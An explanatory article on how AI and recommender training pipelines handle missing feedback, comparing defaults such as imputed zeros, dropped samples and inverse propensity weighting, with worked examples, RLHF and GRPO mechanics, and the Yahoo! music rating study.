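# Missing feedback in AI training: how absent labels are encoded and what models learn from them

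## What is missing feedback, and what can a training pipeline do with it?

Missing feedback is a label, rating, comparison or reward that could have been recorded for a sample but wasn't. A sample is one unit of training data, such as a photograph to classify, a film in a streaming catalogue or a chatbot's answer to a question. In systems that learn from their users, most samples have no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, covered 372 users and about 36,000 conversation turns over nine weeks. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users pressed one on only about 200 turns, or 0.6%.

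A training pipeline, the chain of software that turns such records into a trained model, has to do something with the other 99.4%. It can fill in a number, treat the lack of feedback as a judgment, leave the sample out, or estimate why the feedback is missing. Whichever it does is its default, even if nobody chose it. Training then pushes the model toward whatever the completed record favours, so mishandling the blanks can teach the model the wrong thing.

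### How feedback becomes a training signal

The simplest form of feedback is a label, the answer a model should give for a sample, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The pipeline computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the label, and adjusts the model to reduce it. The pipeline can't compute a loss for an email without a label unless it supplies a label itself.

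A chatbot's answers seldom have a single right label, so developers use people's preferences instead. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They use these preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number for how good the answer is. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The language model being trained is called the policy, which is mathematically a probability distribution over possible responses.

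The usual reward model turns scores into preferences with a short formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A one-point lead gives A a probability of about 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. The formula therefore doesn't set a zero point, and a score of 0 from such a model doesn't mean "bad" or "neutral".

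Some tasks need no human judge. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on a piece of code, and return a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Here, 0 specifically means that the answer failed the check.

Rewards reach the policy through the advantage, a response's reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. An advantage of zero leaves it alone. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, the baseline comes from the policy's own answers. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each with the group's mean reward. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool, gives the formula:

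advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75. Each correct answer is 0.25 above the mean, and the wrong one is 0.75 below it. Training makes the three correct answers more likely and the wrong one less likely. The division only rescales these gaps.

### How feedback goes missing

Feedback is often missing because nobody asked for it. Lambert notes that annotators judging a long conversation normally state a preference only on the final prompt, so the earlier answers get no rating. Likewise, a company that sends one answer in a thousand to human raters hasn't asked for feedback on the rest.

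Feedback can also be withheld, meaning that someone had the chance to give it and did not. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains models on ordinary chat logs, reports that only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, and explains that users often end the conversation once they are satisfied.

Other feedback is missing because observation stopped before the outcome could appear, which statisticians call censoring. For example, a shop may want to know whether customers return a coat within 30 days. On day 10, it knows only that a particular coat has not come back yet. That is partial information rather than a blank, because ten days without a return is some evidence that the customer will keep the coat.

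Feedback can also go missing because of technical failures. A grading program may crash, or a vote may be lost on a bad connection. A response may also be truncated, meaning it reaches the length limit before the model has finished, which can leave the grader with nothing to score. These losses are not necessarily random. If long answers time out more often, and hard questions need long answers, then the failures will occur mostly on hard questions.

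### Three kinds of missingness

That last case raises the question statisticians care about most, whether a value's absence is related to the value itself. They classify missing data using the propensity, the probability that a sample receives feedback. Let y be the sample's true label and x everything else recorded about it.

Data are missing completely at random if the propensity does not depend on x or y. For example, if a clerk spills coffee on a random handful of patient charts and destroys the readings on them, the surviving readings still represent the whole set.

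Data are missing at random if the propensity depends on x but, once x is known, not on y. The name is misleading, and *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains it with simulated blood pressure data. Doctors measure older and sicker patients more often. In the simulation, 80% of young patients without cardiovascular disease have no reading, compared with 10% of elderly patients with it, and the average pressure is 110 in the first group and 135 in the second. The average of the recorded pressures is therefore too high for the whole population. But among patients of the same age group and disease status, those with a reading and those without have similar pressures, so an analyst who knows age and disease status can correct the bias.

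Data are missing not at random if the propensity still depends on y after x is taken into account. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body weight in a doctor's files. A doctor who can see that a patient is overweight has a reason to weigh them, so of two patients whose files are otherwise identical, the heavier is more likely to have a weight on record.

Missing data can change category when someone records more variables. Men may see doctors less and have higher blood pressure, so missing readings look missing not at random until the analyst adds sex to x. The same might be true of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in an app. If phone users vote less than laptop users, and satisfaction doesn't affect whether people vote on either device, recording the device is enough to make the votes missing at random. Recording the device isn't enough if annoyed users vote more than contented ones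 on every device.

No dataset can settle which case applies, because the test would require the missing values. Bhaskaran and Smeeth call missing at random an untestable assumption that has to rest on background knowledge. In *Missing data in ecology*, a review of current methods, Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025) mention tests that compare the categories but also the view that these tests have little practical value. They consider the important distinction to be between ignorable and nonignorable missingness. Under either of the "at random" conditions, an analyst who uses the observed data properly can usually leave the cause of the missingness out of the model, but when data are missing not at random, the analyst has to model the values and the missingness together.

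### Five defaults

An imputed zero is a 0 recorded in place of a missing reward. Whether it is neutral depends on the scale. It marks an answer wrong if 1 means correct and 0 means wrong, but places the answer halfway between thumbs-up and thumbs-down if those are +1 and −1. On a reward model's scale, 0 has no fixed meaning. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) avoid this ambiguity by marking an unobservable reward with ⊥, a symbol distinct from every number. In their example, an agent walks along a corridor with a coin at each end and can see a coin's reward only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. The agent earns the reward whether or not it presses the button, so the best policy is to walk to the larger coin without pressing it, even though the agent then never sees the reward.

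An implicit negative is a sample counted as rejected because nobody marked it as accepted. Treating unmarked samples this way is tempting when a log holds only favourable acts such as clicks, purchases or copied text, because a classifier also needs negative examples. When the labels are 1 and 0, an implicit negative is recorded as the same value as an imputed zero. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that a user may read a useful answer and not copy it.

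The opposite approach treats silence as approval, counting a sample as accepted because nobody complained. This is reasonable when dissatisfied people reliably complain, as they do when a parcel never arrives. It is much less reasonable for a mediocre paragraph, which most readers will abandon without complaining.

A pipeline can drop samples with missing feedback by leaving them out of the training loss, which engineers also call masking. A dropped sample has no effect on the model, whereas a reward of zero can have a large one, as it did in the group of four answers above. But dropping samples also means the model learns only from the cases where somebody responded.

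The remaining option is an explicit model of why feedback is absent. One version, inverse propensity weighting, counts each observed label 1/propensity times, so that it stands in for similar unobserved ones. Wang and colleagues build a fuller version for copied answers. They treat a copy as the product of two hidden facts, each equal to 1 or 0:

copy = (the user liked the answer) × (the user acts on such answers).

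Of the four combinations, only "liked and acted" leaves a trace in the log, so the other three look identical. The method estimates both facts together and divides each uncopied answer among those three according to their probability. Such a model can recover information that cruder defaults lose, but only if its description of people's behaviour is roughly accurate.

### A worked example with 100 responses

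Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses and 60 of them satisfy their users, so the true satisfaction rate is 60%. Six of the 60 satisfied users press thumbs-up, 12 of the 40 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, and the other 82 don't vote. The pipeline receives 18 votes and 82 blanks, and each default for handling the blanks gives a different estimate of the satisfaction rate.

| Default | What happens to the 82 silent responses | Estimated satisfaction rate |
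|---|---|---|
| Imputed zero (1 = satisfied, 0 = not) | Each enters the average as 0 | 6 of 100, or 6% |
| Implicit negative | Each counts as a rejection | 6 of 100, or 6% |
| Silence as approval | Each counts as an approval | 88 of 100, or 88% |
| Dropped sample | None enters the average | 6 of 18, or 33% |
| Explicit model with the correct propensities | The 18 votes stand in for them | 60 of 100, or 60% |

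Dropping the silent users makes a satisfied majority look like a dissatisfied one, because the two groups vote at different rates. Satisfied users have a voting propensity of 10% (6/60), and dissatisfied users have one of 30% (12/40). If both groups had voted at 10%, the log would hold six thumbs-up and four thumbs-down, and dropping the silent users would have given the correct satisfaction rate of 60%. The weighted estimate in the last row corrects for the difference in voting rates by counting each thumbs-up ten times and each thumbs-down three and a third times, which gives 60 satisfied users and 40 dissatisfied ones.

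Those weights came from knowing the truth in advance. The log alone is consistent with any satisfaction rate from 6% to 88%, because the 82 silent users might all have been unhappy or all satisfied. Treating silence as rejection gives 6%, and treating it as approval gives 88%. Any estimate in between depends on an assumption, stated or not, about which users stay silent.

Changing the reward scale does not fix the problem with recording missing feedback as 0. If a thumbs-up is +1, a thumbs-down is −1 and silence is 0, the average reward is −0.06, whereas with complete feedback it would be +0.20.

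In the example, dissatisfied users give feedback more often, and some evidence supports this. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which uses hand-annotated chat logs, reports frequent negative feedback in users' later turns and little positive feedback anywhere. But thumbs ratings can be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings from October 2024 and 73.4% of those from November were positive, with the caveat that the users who rate are a self-selected group. These figures don't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to rate, because that depends on what share of all answers satisfied users. If 90% did, a positive share of 75% would mean that dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. If only 60% did, it would mean that satisfied users were twice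 as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones.

A wrong overall rate may do little damage by itself, since training mostly compares responses with one another. The damage comes when feedback is missing more often for some kinds of response than for others. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it. A reward model trained to treat uncopied responses as bad will score conversational replies too low. Probability theory gives the exact conditions under which this kind of bias arises.

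Any of these outcomes can happen without anyone choosing it, because a pipeline's code must either produce a number for each sample or skip it. A ratings column that starts at 0 imputes zeros. A query that matches answers to votes may discard every answer without a vote, and an averaging function that ignores blanks also drops samples. In Hugging Face's trainer, truncated responses stay in the loss unless the user changes a setting.

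## When does missing feedback bias what is learned?

For a yes/no label, three numbers determine how wrong each default will be. Let m be the true approval rate for a kind of response, meaning the share of users it satisfies. Let p1 be the chance that a satisfied user gives feedback, and p0 the chance that a dissatisfied user does. A response then gets a thumbs-up with probability m·p1, a thumbs-down with probability (1 − m)·p0, and otherwise no feedback.

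Dropping the silent users leaves only the votes, so the estimated approval rate is

m·p1 / (m·p1 + (1 − m)·p0).

Unless users are unanimous, this equals m only if p1 = p0. Dropping responses without feedback multiplies the true odds, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, by p1/p0. In the earlier example of 100 responses, p1/p0 was one third, which cut the odds from 1.5 to 0.5 and the approval rate from 60% to 33%.

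Imputing zeros gives an estimate of m·p1. The value of p0 makes no difference, because a thumbs-down and a silence both count as 0. The estimate is too low unless every satisfied user votes, but it still ranks the kinds of response correctly if p1 is the same for all of them, because every approval rate is then multiplied by the same factor. Dropping missing votes keeps the order right if the ratio p1/p0 is the same for every kind. Treating silence as approval gives 1 − (1 − m)·p0, which keeps the order right if p0 is the same for every kind.

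### An example in which the worse style wins

Suppose a chatbot answers in two styles. Style A is brief, and 80% of users are satisfied with it. Satisfied users take their answer and leave, so only 5% of them vote, compared with 40% of dissatisfied users. Style B is chatty and satisfies 50% of users. Its users vote 20% of the time whether they are satisfied or not. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 responses in each style.

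| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 500 |
| Thumbs-up | 40 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 100 |
| Silent | 880 | 800 |
| Approval rate, silent users dropped | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Approval rate, zeros imputed | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Approval rate, silence as approval | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Approval rate, inverse propensity weighting with the true propensities | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Dropping missing labels and imputing zeros both rank B above A, although A satisfies far more people. Treating silence as approval ranks them correctly, but only narrowly and partly by luck. It would also have favoured B if more than half of A's dissatisfied users had complained.

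### Why the order matters more than the level

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and Wang and colleagues write the RLHF objective this way. Adding a constant to every reward raises every policy's expected reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. It also doesn't change the advantage, because if every answer in a group gains five points, the group's mean rises by five points too.

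The constant can even differ between prompts, as long as all answers to the same prompt share it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that preference comparisons can't reveal such a shift.

When imputed zeros reverse the ranking of two styles, the error doesn't cancel out in training. Suppose the policy uses style A for a share q of its answers and the other style for the rest. The true satisfaction rate is 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. With imputed zeros, the average recorded reward is 0.04q + 0.10(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0. Training would therefore remove style A, and satisfaction would be 50% instead of the achievable 80%.

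Even the small gap between 0.04 and 0.10 can do harm, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two answers in each style and is scored by a reward model that has learned these averages, the division makes the advantages as large as the true scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would have produced, but with the signs reversed.

Some biases come close to a harmless shift. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how to estimate the value of a policy from records collected under a different one. In one test, they took 4,490 complete records of hospital patients with sepsis, cut some short with a probability that depended on the patient's next, unseen condition, and estimated the value of four treatment policies. The complete records gave values from 1.08 to 2.37. Ignoring the missing parts lowered all four estimates by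 between 0.57 and 0.72 but did not change the order of the policies. The missing data happened to affect all four policies about equally, unlike in the two-style example, where users respond to the two styles differently.

### Inverse propensity weighting

For n responses, the inverse propensity weighting estimate of the approval rate is

(1/n) × the sum of oᵢ·yᵢ / eᵢ.

Here yᵢ is 1 if user i was satisfied and 0 if not, oᵢ is 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 if not, and eᵢ is the propensity. A silent user contributes 0, so the formula doesn't need the missing labels. Each label enters the sum with probability eᵢ and is weighted by 1/eᵢ when it does, so its expected contribution is yᵢ, the same as with complete feedback. For style A, dividing the 40 thumbs-up by 0.05 gives an estimated 800 satisfied users out of 1,000.

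This works only if the analyst knows the propensities and none of them is zero. If satisfied users of some style never vote, there are no thumbs-up to multiply. Errors in the propensities also cause errors in the estimate. An analyst who believed that 10% of A's satisfied users vote, when only 5% do, would estimate A's approval rate at 0.40 and again conclude that B is better.

Propensities are easiest to know when the missing feedback results from the system's own choices. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) uses the example of internet advertising, where a company learns whether a user clicked on the ads it showed but learns nothing about the ads it didn't show. The company's software picked the ads, so engineers can record the probability of each pick. Users decide whether to vote on a chatbot's response or rate an item in a recommender system,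 so anyone who applies the same weights there has to estimate how likely a satisfied user is to respond.

Small propensities make the estimate noisy, even when they are correct. A satisfied user with propensity e contributes 1/e with probability e and 0 otherwise, so the variance of that contribution is (1 − e)/e. This is 1 when half of such users vote, 19 when 5% do and 99 when 1% do. In the example, chance would typically move A's count of thumbs-up by about six, up or down. Each thumbs-up has a weight of 20, so the estimated approval rate would move by about 12 percentage points. The same calculation for B gives about 4.5 points. Engineers often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but doing so brings back some of the bias.

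### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator adds a second source of information, a model that predicts the label from recorded features. If gᵢ is the prediction for response i, the estimate is

(1/n) × the sum of [gᵢ + oᵢ·(yᵢ − gᵢ) / eᵢ].

The doubly robust estimator starts with a predicted label for every response. Where a real label exists, a second term weights up the prediction's error so that it also corrects the predictions for similar users who gave no feedback. Dudík and colleagues show that the remaining bias is the average of Δ·δ, where Δ is the prediction's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the estimated one. The estimator is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either factor is zero.

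The doubly robust estimate multiplies the two models' errors, so its own error can be small even when both models are somewhat wrong. Suppose the true approval rate is 0.80, the prediction is 0.10 too high, and the analyst estimates a propensity of 6.25% when the true value is 5%, which makes δ equal to 0.2. Using the predictions alone gives an error of 0.10, and using the weights alone gives an error of 0.16. The doubly robust estimate is off by 0.02.

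It is usually also less noisy, because the large weights multiply only the prediction's errors rather than the whole label. With an approval rate of 0.80, a correct propensity of 5% for everyone and a prediction that is off by 0.10, the variance per response falls from about 15.4 to 3.4. Most of the remaining variance comes from chance differences in which users vote, and no prediction of the average can remove it.

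Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. For each example they revealed the outcome of one randomly chosen label and hid the rest, so they knew the propensities exactly. Over 500 repetitions, weighting and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors overall. A linear prediction model used alone had a much larger bias.

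That experiment met a condition that the usual versions of both estimators require: once the features are known, the propensity does not vary with the label. The two-style example violates this condition. Style A received feedback on 120 of its 1,000 responses, so an analyst with no other information would estimate a propensity of 12% for every user. Dividing the 40 thumbs-up by 0.12 gives about 333 satisfied users out of 1,000, or 0.33, the same result as ignoring users who gave no feedback. The doubly robust estimator also gives 0.33, because a model trained on the votes predicts 0.33 and its errors on those votes average zero. This estimator needs only the propensity estimate or the prediction model to be right, but here both are wrong because users' satisfaction affects whether they vote.

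How much bias weighting on features removes depends on the features. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines what happens to tests of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful when researchers keep only the problems that the model answered correctly. The rate they wanted to measure was known to be 50.7% over all problems, and it was about seven percentage points higher among the correctly answered ones. Weights based on the number of steps in a problem removed 23% of that gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%. The largest weight was 3.83, so extreme weights do not explain why most of the gap remained. Correct answers probably differed from incorrect ones in ways that the number of steps did not capture.

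### Why the log alone cannot repair the bias

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. For Bayesian and likelihood-based methods, the data must be missing at random, and the parameters of the missingness process must be distinct from those of the data, which roughly means that the analyst could learn nothing about one set from knowing the other. Rubin describes these as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct inferences.

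The votes show why. If a style receives U thumbs-up, D thumbs-down and S silences, the likelihood of that record is

(m·p1)^U × ((1 − m)·p0)^D × (1 − m·p1 − (1 − m)·p0)^S.

When p1 and p0 are both equal to some p, this splits into two factors:

[m^U × (1 − m)^D] × [p^(U+D) × (1 − p)^S].

The second factor doesn't contain m, so an analyst estimating m can ignore it. The first factor is largest at m = U/(U + D), which is the same estimate we get by dropping the silent users, so dropping them is correct in this case.

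When p1 and p0 differ, the likelihood no longer splits, and it has three unknowns while the log gives only two independent frequencies. For style A, the equations are m·p1 = 0.04 and (1 − m)·p0 = 0.08. The true values, m = 0.8, p1 = 0.05 and p0 = 0.40, fit both equations. The values m = 1/3 and p1 = p0 = 0.12 fit them equally well, but they would mean that the votes are missing completely at random and style A is bad.

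Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues prove in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which data are missing not at random, there is a model in which data are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing values.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't remove the bias, and it can make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues showed this in a simulation where subjects with higher rewards were more likely to drop out. With 500 subjects, ignoring the dropouts gave a bias of −0.60, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. With 1,000 subjects, the bias was −0.61, but the intervals were narrower around the wrong value and contained the true value only 82% of the time. When dropout depended only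 on data already recorded, ignoring it gave a bias of −0.03 at both sample sizes.

### Repairs that bring in outside assumptions

An analyst can get further by making an assumption about how outcomes and missingness are related. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) gives the classic method and applies it to women's labour supply, where economists see wages only for women who have paid work. In the model, a woman's wage is xβ + u, and she works if zγ + v is above zero, where x and z hold recorded features and u and v are everything else. If u and v are correlated, the average of u among working women isn't zero and varies with z. An ordinary regression on working women leaves out this average, so it has the same kind of bias as any regression that omits a relevant variable.

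Heckman's remedy has two stages. The first uses data on all the women, working or not, to estimate how likely each is to work. The analyst calculates the missing average from these estimates, and the second stage adds it to the wage regression as an extra variable. If u and v are jointly normal, the average is proportional to φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ), the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability.

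The shape of the correction comes from assuming a normal distribution, which nobody can check against wages that were never observed. The method depends less on this assumption if z includes a variable that affects whether the outcome is observed but has no effect on the outcome itself. A chatbot company could create such a variable by showing a larger feedback button to a random half of its users.

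A shadow variable works the other way round. It is related to the outcome, but has no connection with whether feedback arrives once the outcome is known. Suppose the company records whether each user comes back the next day. Among style A's voters, 70% of the satisfied and 30% of the dissatisfied return. Among all 1,000 users, 62% return. If silent users return at the same rates as voters with the same opinion, then

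0.70·m + 0.30·(1 − m) = 0.62,

which gives m = 0.8, the correct answer, without any propensities.

The result depends entirely on this assumption, though, and people who vote may be keener users. If satisfied users who stay silent return only 50% of the time, the overall return rate falls to 46.8% and the same equation gives m = 0.42, which makes Style B look better again.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) apply this idea to sequences of decisions, such as those in medical treatment. Their shadow variable is the patient's next recorded condition. They learn from the observed cases how the next condition reflects the reward, then use that relationship to fill in missing rewards. They tested the method on records of 13,943 sepsis patients by deleting between 20% and 80% of the rewards, with a probability that depended on the reward.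 Their estimates stayed close to the one from complete data. Ignoring the gaps, filling them by ordinary regression, and weighting all gave larger biases, which grew with the share missing. Because the researchers created the gaps, the experiment doesn't show whether gaps in real hospital records satisfy the assumption. They acknowledge that unrecorded influences on missingness could bias the method.

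### How much can be known without assumptions?

The economist Charles Manski instead asked what an analyst can conclude from the data without assuming anything about the missing part. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes his original problem. A researcher interviews a sample of homeless people and wants to know how many have a home six months later, but can find only some of them by then.

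For a yes/no outcome, Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives the range that follows:

- lowest possible rate = share of the whole sample observed to be "yes"
- highest possible rate = that share + share missing.

These are the worst-case bounds, which were 6% and 88% in the example of 100 responses. The approval rate is between 0.04 and 0.92 for style A and between 0.10 and 0.90 for style B. A's rate could be up to 0.82 higher than B's or up to 0.86 lower, so the data don't show which style has the higher rate.

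Each range is as wide as the share of feedback that is missing. Two ranges between 0 and 1 can be separate only if their widths add up to less than 1, so worst-case bounds can rank two styles only if the missing shares add up to less than 100%. Here they add up to 168%. For a product like Cider Chat, where 99.4% of turns had no vote, they would add up to almost 200%.

Assumptions narrow the ranges, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Suppose an analyst assumes only that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to vote as satisfied ones. The estimate from dropping missing votes then becomes the lower bound, and the ranges shrink to 0.33–0.92 for A and 0.50–0.90 for B, which still overlap.

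Given these votes, which style is better depends on k = p0/p1, the number of times likelier a dissatisfied user is to vote than a satisfied one. The true odds of satisfaction equal the odds among the votes multiplied by k. The odds among the votes are 0.5 for A (40 to 80) and 1 for B (100 to 100), so A is better exactly when its k is more than twice B's. In the example, k is 8 for A and 1 for B, so A is better. An analyst who assumes that k is about the same for both styles will wrongly pick B and can't discover the mistake from the log.

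### A random sample that always gets a label

Molinari points out that this kind of identification problem doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Solving it takes a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer missing values. For a chatbot, the simplest way to get such data is for the company to choose some responses at random and obtain a label for every one, whether or not the user would have volunteered it. Random selection makes p1 and p0 equal within the sample, and the plain average is unbiased.

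A small sample can be enough to rank A first. With 100 labeled responses in each style, the standard error is 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, so the true gap of 0.30 is almost five times the standard error of the difference. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with the same confidence would take roughly 100 times as many labels.

If the volunteered votes are trustworthy, the company can save some effort by sampling only the silent users. Of A's 880 silent users, 760 (86%) were satisfied. The company can estimate that percentage from 100 labels, use it to estimate the number of satisfied silent users, and add the 40 known thumbs-up. The resulting estimate of the overall approval rate has a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.04 if the 100 labels came from a sample of all users. The company can also sample some kinds of response more heavily than others and correct for this with inverse propensity weights,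 which are exact here because the company set the sampling probabilities.

The labels have to arrive for nearly everyone chosen. If the company emails 100 users of each style and 80 in each group reply, the worst-case bounds for each style are 0.20 wide. Suppose 64 of the replies about A and 40 of those about B are positive. The ranges are then 0.64–0.84 and 0.40–0.60, which don't overlap, so the company can still rank A above B. If only a few users reply, the survey has the same problem as the thumbs buttons.

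Using paid raters avoids the problem of users declining to give feedback, but the raters may not want what the users wanted. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A rater without medical training might mark down an answer that pleased the doctor who asked for it, and the label would then record the rater's preference instead of the doctor's.

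A random sample also makes the volunteered votes more useful. Once the company has used the sample to estimate that m is about 0.8 for style A, the two equations from the log give p1 = 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 and p0 = 0.08/0.2 = 0.40. The weighting formula needs these propensities, and the company can apply them to later votes on the same style. They remain valid only while users' voting habits stay the same. A redesigned feedback button could change those habits, so the company has to continue some random sampling for as long as it uses the votes.

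## Does an item that nobody rated or clicked count as disliked?

Researchers have studied missing feedback longest in recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for each user. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, report that typical datasets have ratings in only 1% to 5% of the cells.

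The ratings that do exist are very high. When YouTube used star ratings, about 90% of them were five stars. People may have liked most of what they found there, or they may have rated mostly what they liked. Recorded ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers needed ratings of items that users hadn't chosen themselves.

### The Yahoo! Music study

LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, let listeners rate songs from one to five stars and used the ratings to decide what to play them next. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes a study that ran on the service in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, and each song came with a 30-second clip. The researchers focused on 5,400 of the 35,786 participants who had already rated at least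 ten of the 1,000 songs in normal use, so they had both volunteered ratings and ratings of random songs from the same listeners.

Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. The survey setting doesn't seem to be the reason, because about 1,700 of the survey ratings were for songs the same listener had also rated in normal use, and the two ratings mostly agreed.

The researchers estimated the propensity for each star value by comparing the two sets of ratings for 400 of the listeners. They had also asked listeners how often they rate songs that they hate, don't like, feel neutral about, like or love. The table matches those five answers to the five stars.

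| Listener's opinion of the song | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the service has the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star (hate) | 78% | 1.4% |
| 2 stars (don't like) | 64% | 1.1% |
| 3 stars (neutral) | 37% | 2.7% |
| 4 stars (like) | 73% | 6.3% |
| 5 stars (love) | 94% | 22.5% |

LaunchCast was 16 times as likely to have a rating for a song the listener loved as for one the listener hated. Yet most listeners said they very often rated songs they hated, which makes sense because rating was their only control over what the station played. The likely reason for the difference is that LaunchCast seldom played them songs they hated. If so, much of the feedback was missing because listeners never heard the songs.

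Propensities this uneven badly distort average ratings. If a song's true ratings were spread evenly from one to five stars, they would average 3.0. With the propensities in the table, the recorded ratings would average 4.4 and the missing ones 2.9.

To see how this affects predictions, the researchers built a model that groups listeners with similar tastes. They trained it on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. A version that ignored the missing ratings was wrong by 1.21 stars on average, compared with 0.71 stars for a version that included the propensities in the table. Making the first version more flexible helped it fit the volunteered ratings but slightly increased its error on random songs.

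The large improvement depended on estimating the propensities from some random ratings. The researchers also used the good estimates as a prior and let the model adjust the propensities while it learned listeners' tastes. This worked better than ignoring the missing ratings, but much worse than keeping the propensities fixed. The model tended to converge on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. Volunteered ratings alone can't rule out such solutions, as the previous section showed for thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

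The study is limited to people who chose to join and songs that already had at least 500 ratings, so it doesn't cover obscure music.

### How an ordinary accuracy test hides the bias

Developers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the recorded ratings and checking how well it predicts them. Marlin and colleagues give an extreme example of how this test can fail. Suppose users rate only the items they would give five stars. A model trained on those ratings will predict five stars for everything and have no error on the hidden ratings. But if users would give every unrated item one star, the model's predictions for those items will be as wrong as possible.

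Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, found a milder form of this in the Yahoo! data. They trained five models on volunteered ratings and tested each one on held-out volunteered ratings and on ratings of random songs. Three of the models ignored the missing ratings, and two included a model of why ratings were missing.

On the volunteered ratings, the simplest model that ignored missingness made significantly smaller errors than the two that modeled it, but those two did better than all the others on random songs. A team that relied on the usual test, with volunteered ratings, would have picked the wrong model. Marlin and Zemel argue that random songs are the better test because a recommender has to find items the user hasn't rated yet.

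They also compared how well the models ranked ten songs for each listener. The simple model did as well as the two with a missingness model on volunteered songs, but worse on random songs. This test is less convincing because most random songs had low ratings, so it may mostly measure how well a model separates bad songs from mediocre ones. A recommender has to find the few songs the listener will love.

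### Filling in a low rating

If people mostly rate what they like, a missing rating is itself a hint that the user wouldn't like the item much. Harald Steck of Bell Labs built a training method on this idea in *Training and Testing of Recommender Systems on Data Missing not at Random* (2010). A patent application, Steck (2012), in *Recommender System with Training Function Based on Non-Random Missing Data*, gives the details. The method writes the same value into every blank cell and then minimizes

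sum over all users and items of w × [(recorded or filled-in rating − predicted rating)² + penalty for large parameters].

Filled-in ratings get their own weight, w, which can be smaller than the weight of real ratings. The model's prediction starts at the filled-in value and moves away from it only as far as the data support. Developers try several values and weights and keep the combination that produces the best rankings.

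Steck tested the method on two film datasets, MovieLens and Netflix, which contained ratings for about 4% and 1% of all possible user-film pairs. He measured the top-k hit rate, the share of a user's five-star films that appear among the first k recommendations. Filling in the missing ratings raised this rate by roughly 40–50% compared with training only on recorded ratings. In *A Generalized Probabilistic Framework and its Variants for Training Top-k Recommender Systems*, Steck and Xin later used Bayesian reasoning to derive a very similar formula. This approach lets the analyst build in beliefs about why ratings are missing.

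The Yahoo! figures show why a low value can be reasonable. In the example of the evenly rated song, the missing ratings averaged 2.9 and the recorded ones 4.4, so filling in 3 would be much more accurate than assuming the missing ratings resemble the recorded ones. The blanks also contain information about taste. If someone has rated 200 westerns and no romances, the recorded ratings alone give a model little basis for ranking romances low for that person.

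Steck tested on recorded ratings alone, though, so the hit rate is unbiased only if a user's five-star ratings are missing at random. If people are more likely to rate a blockbuster they love than an obscure film they love just as much, the test will favour systems that recommend blockbusters.

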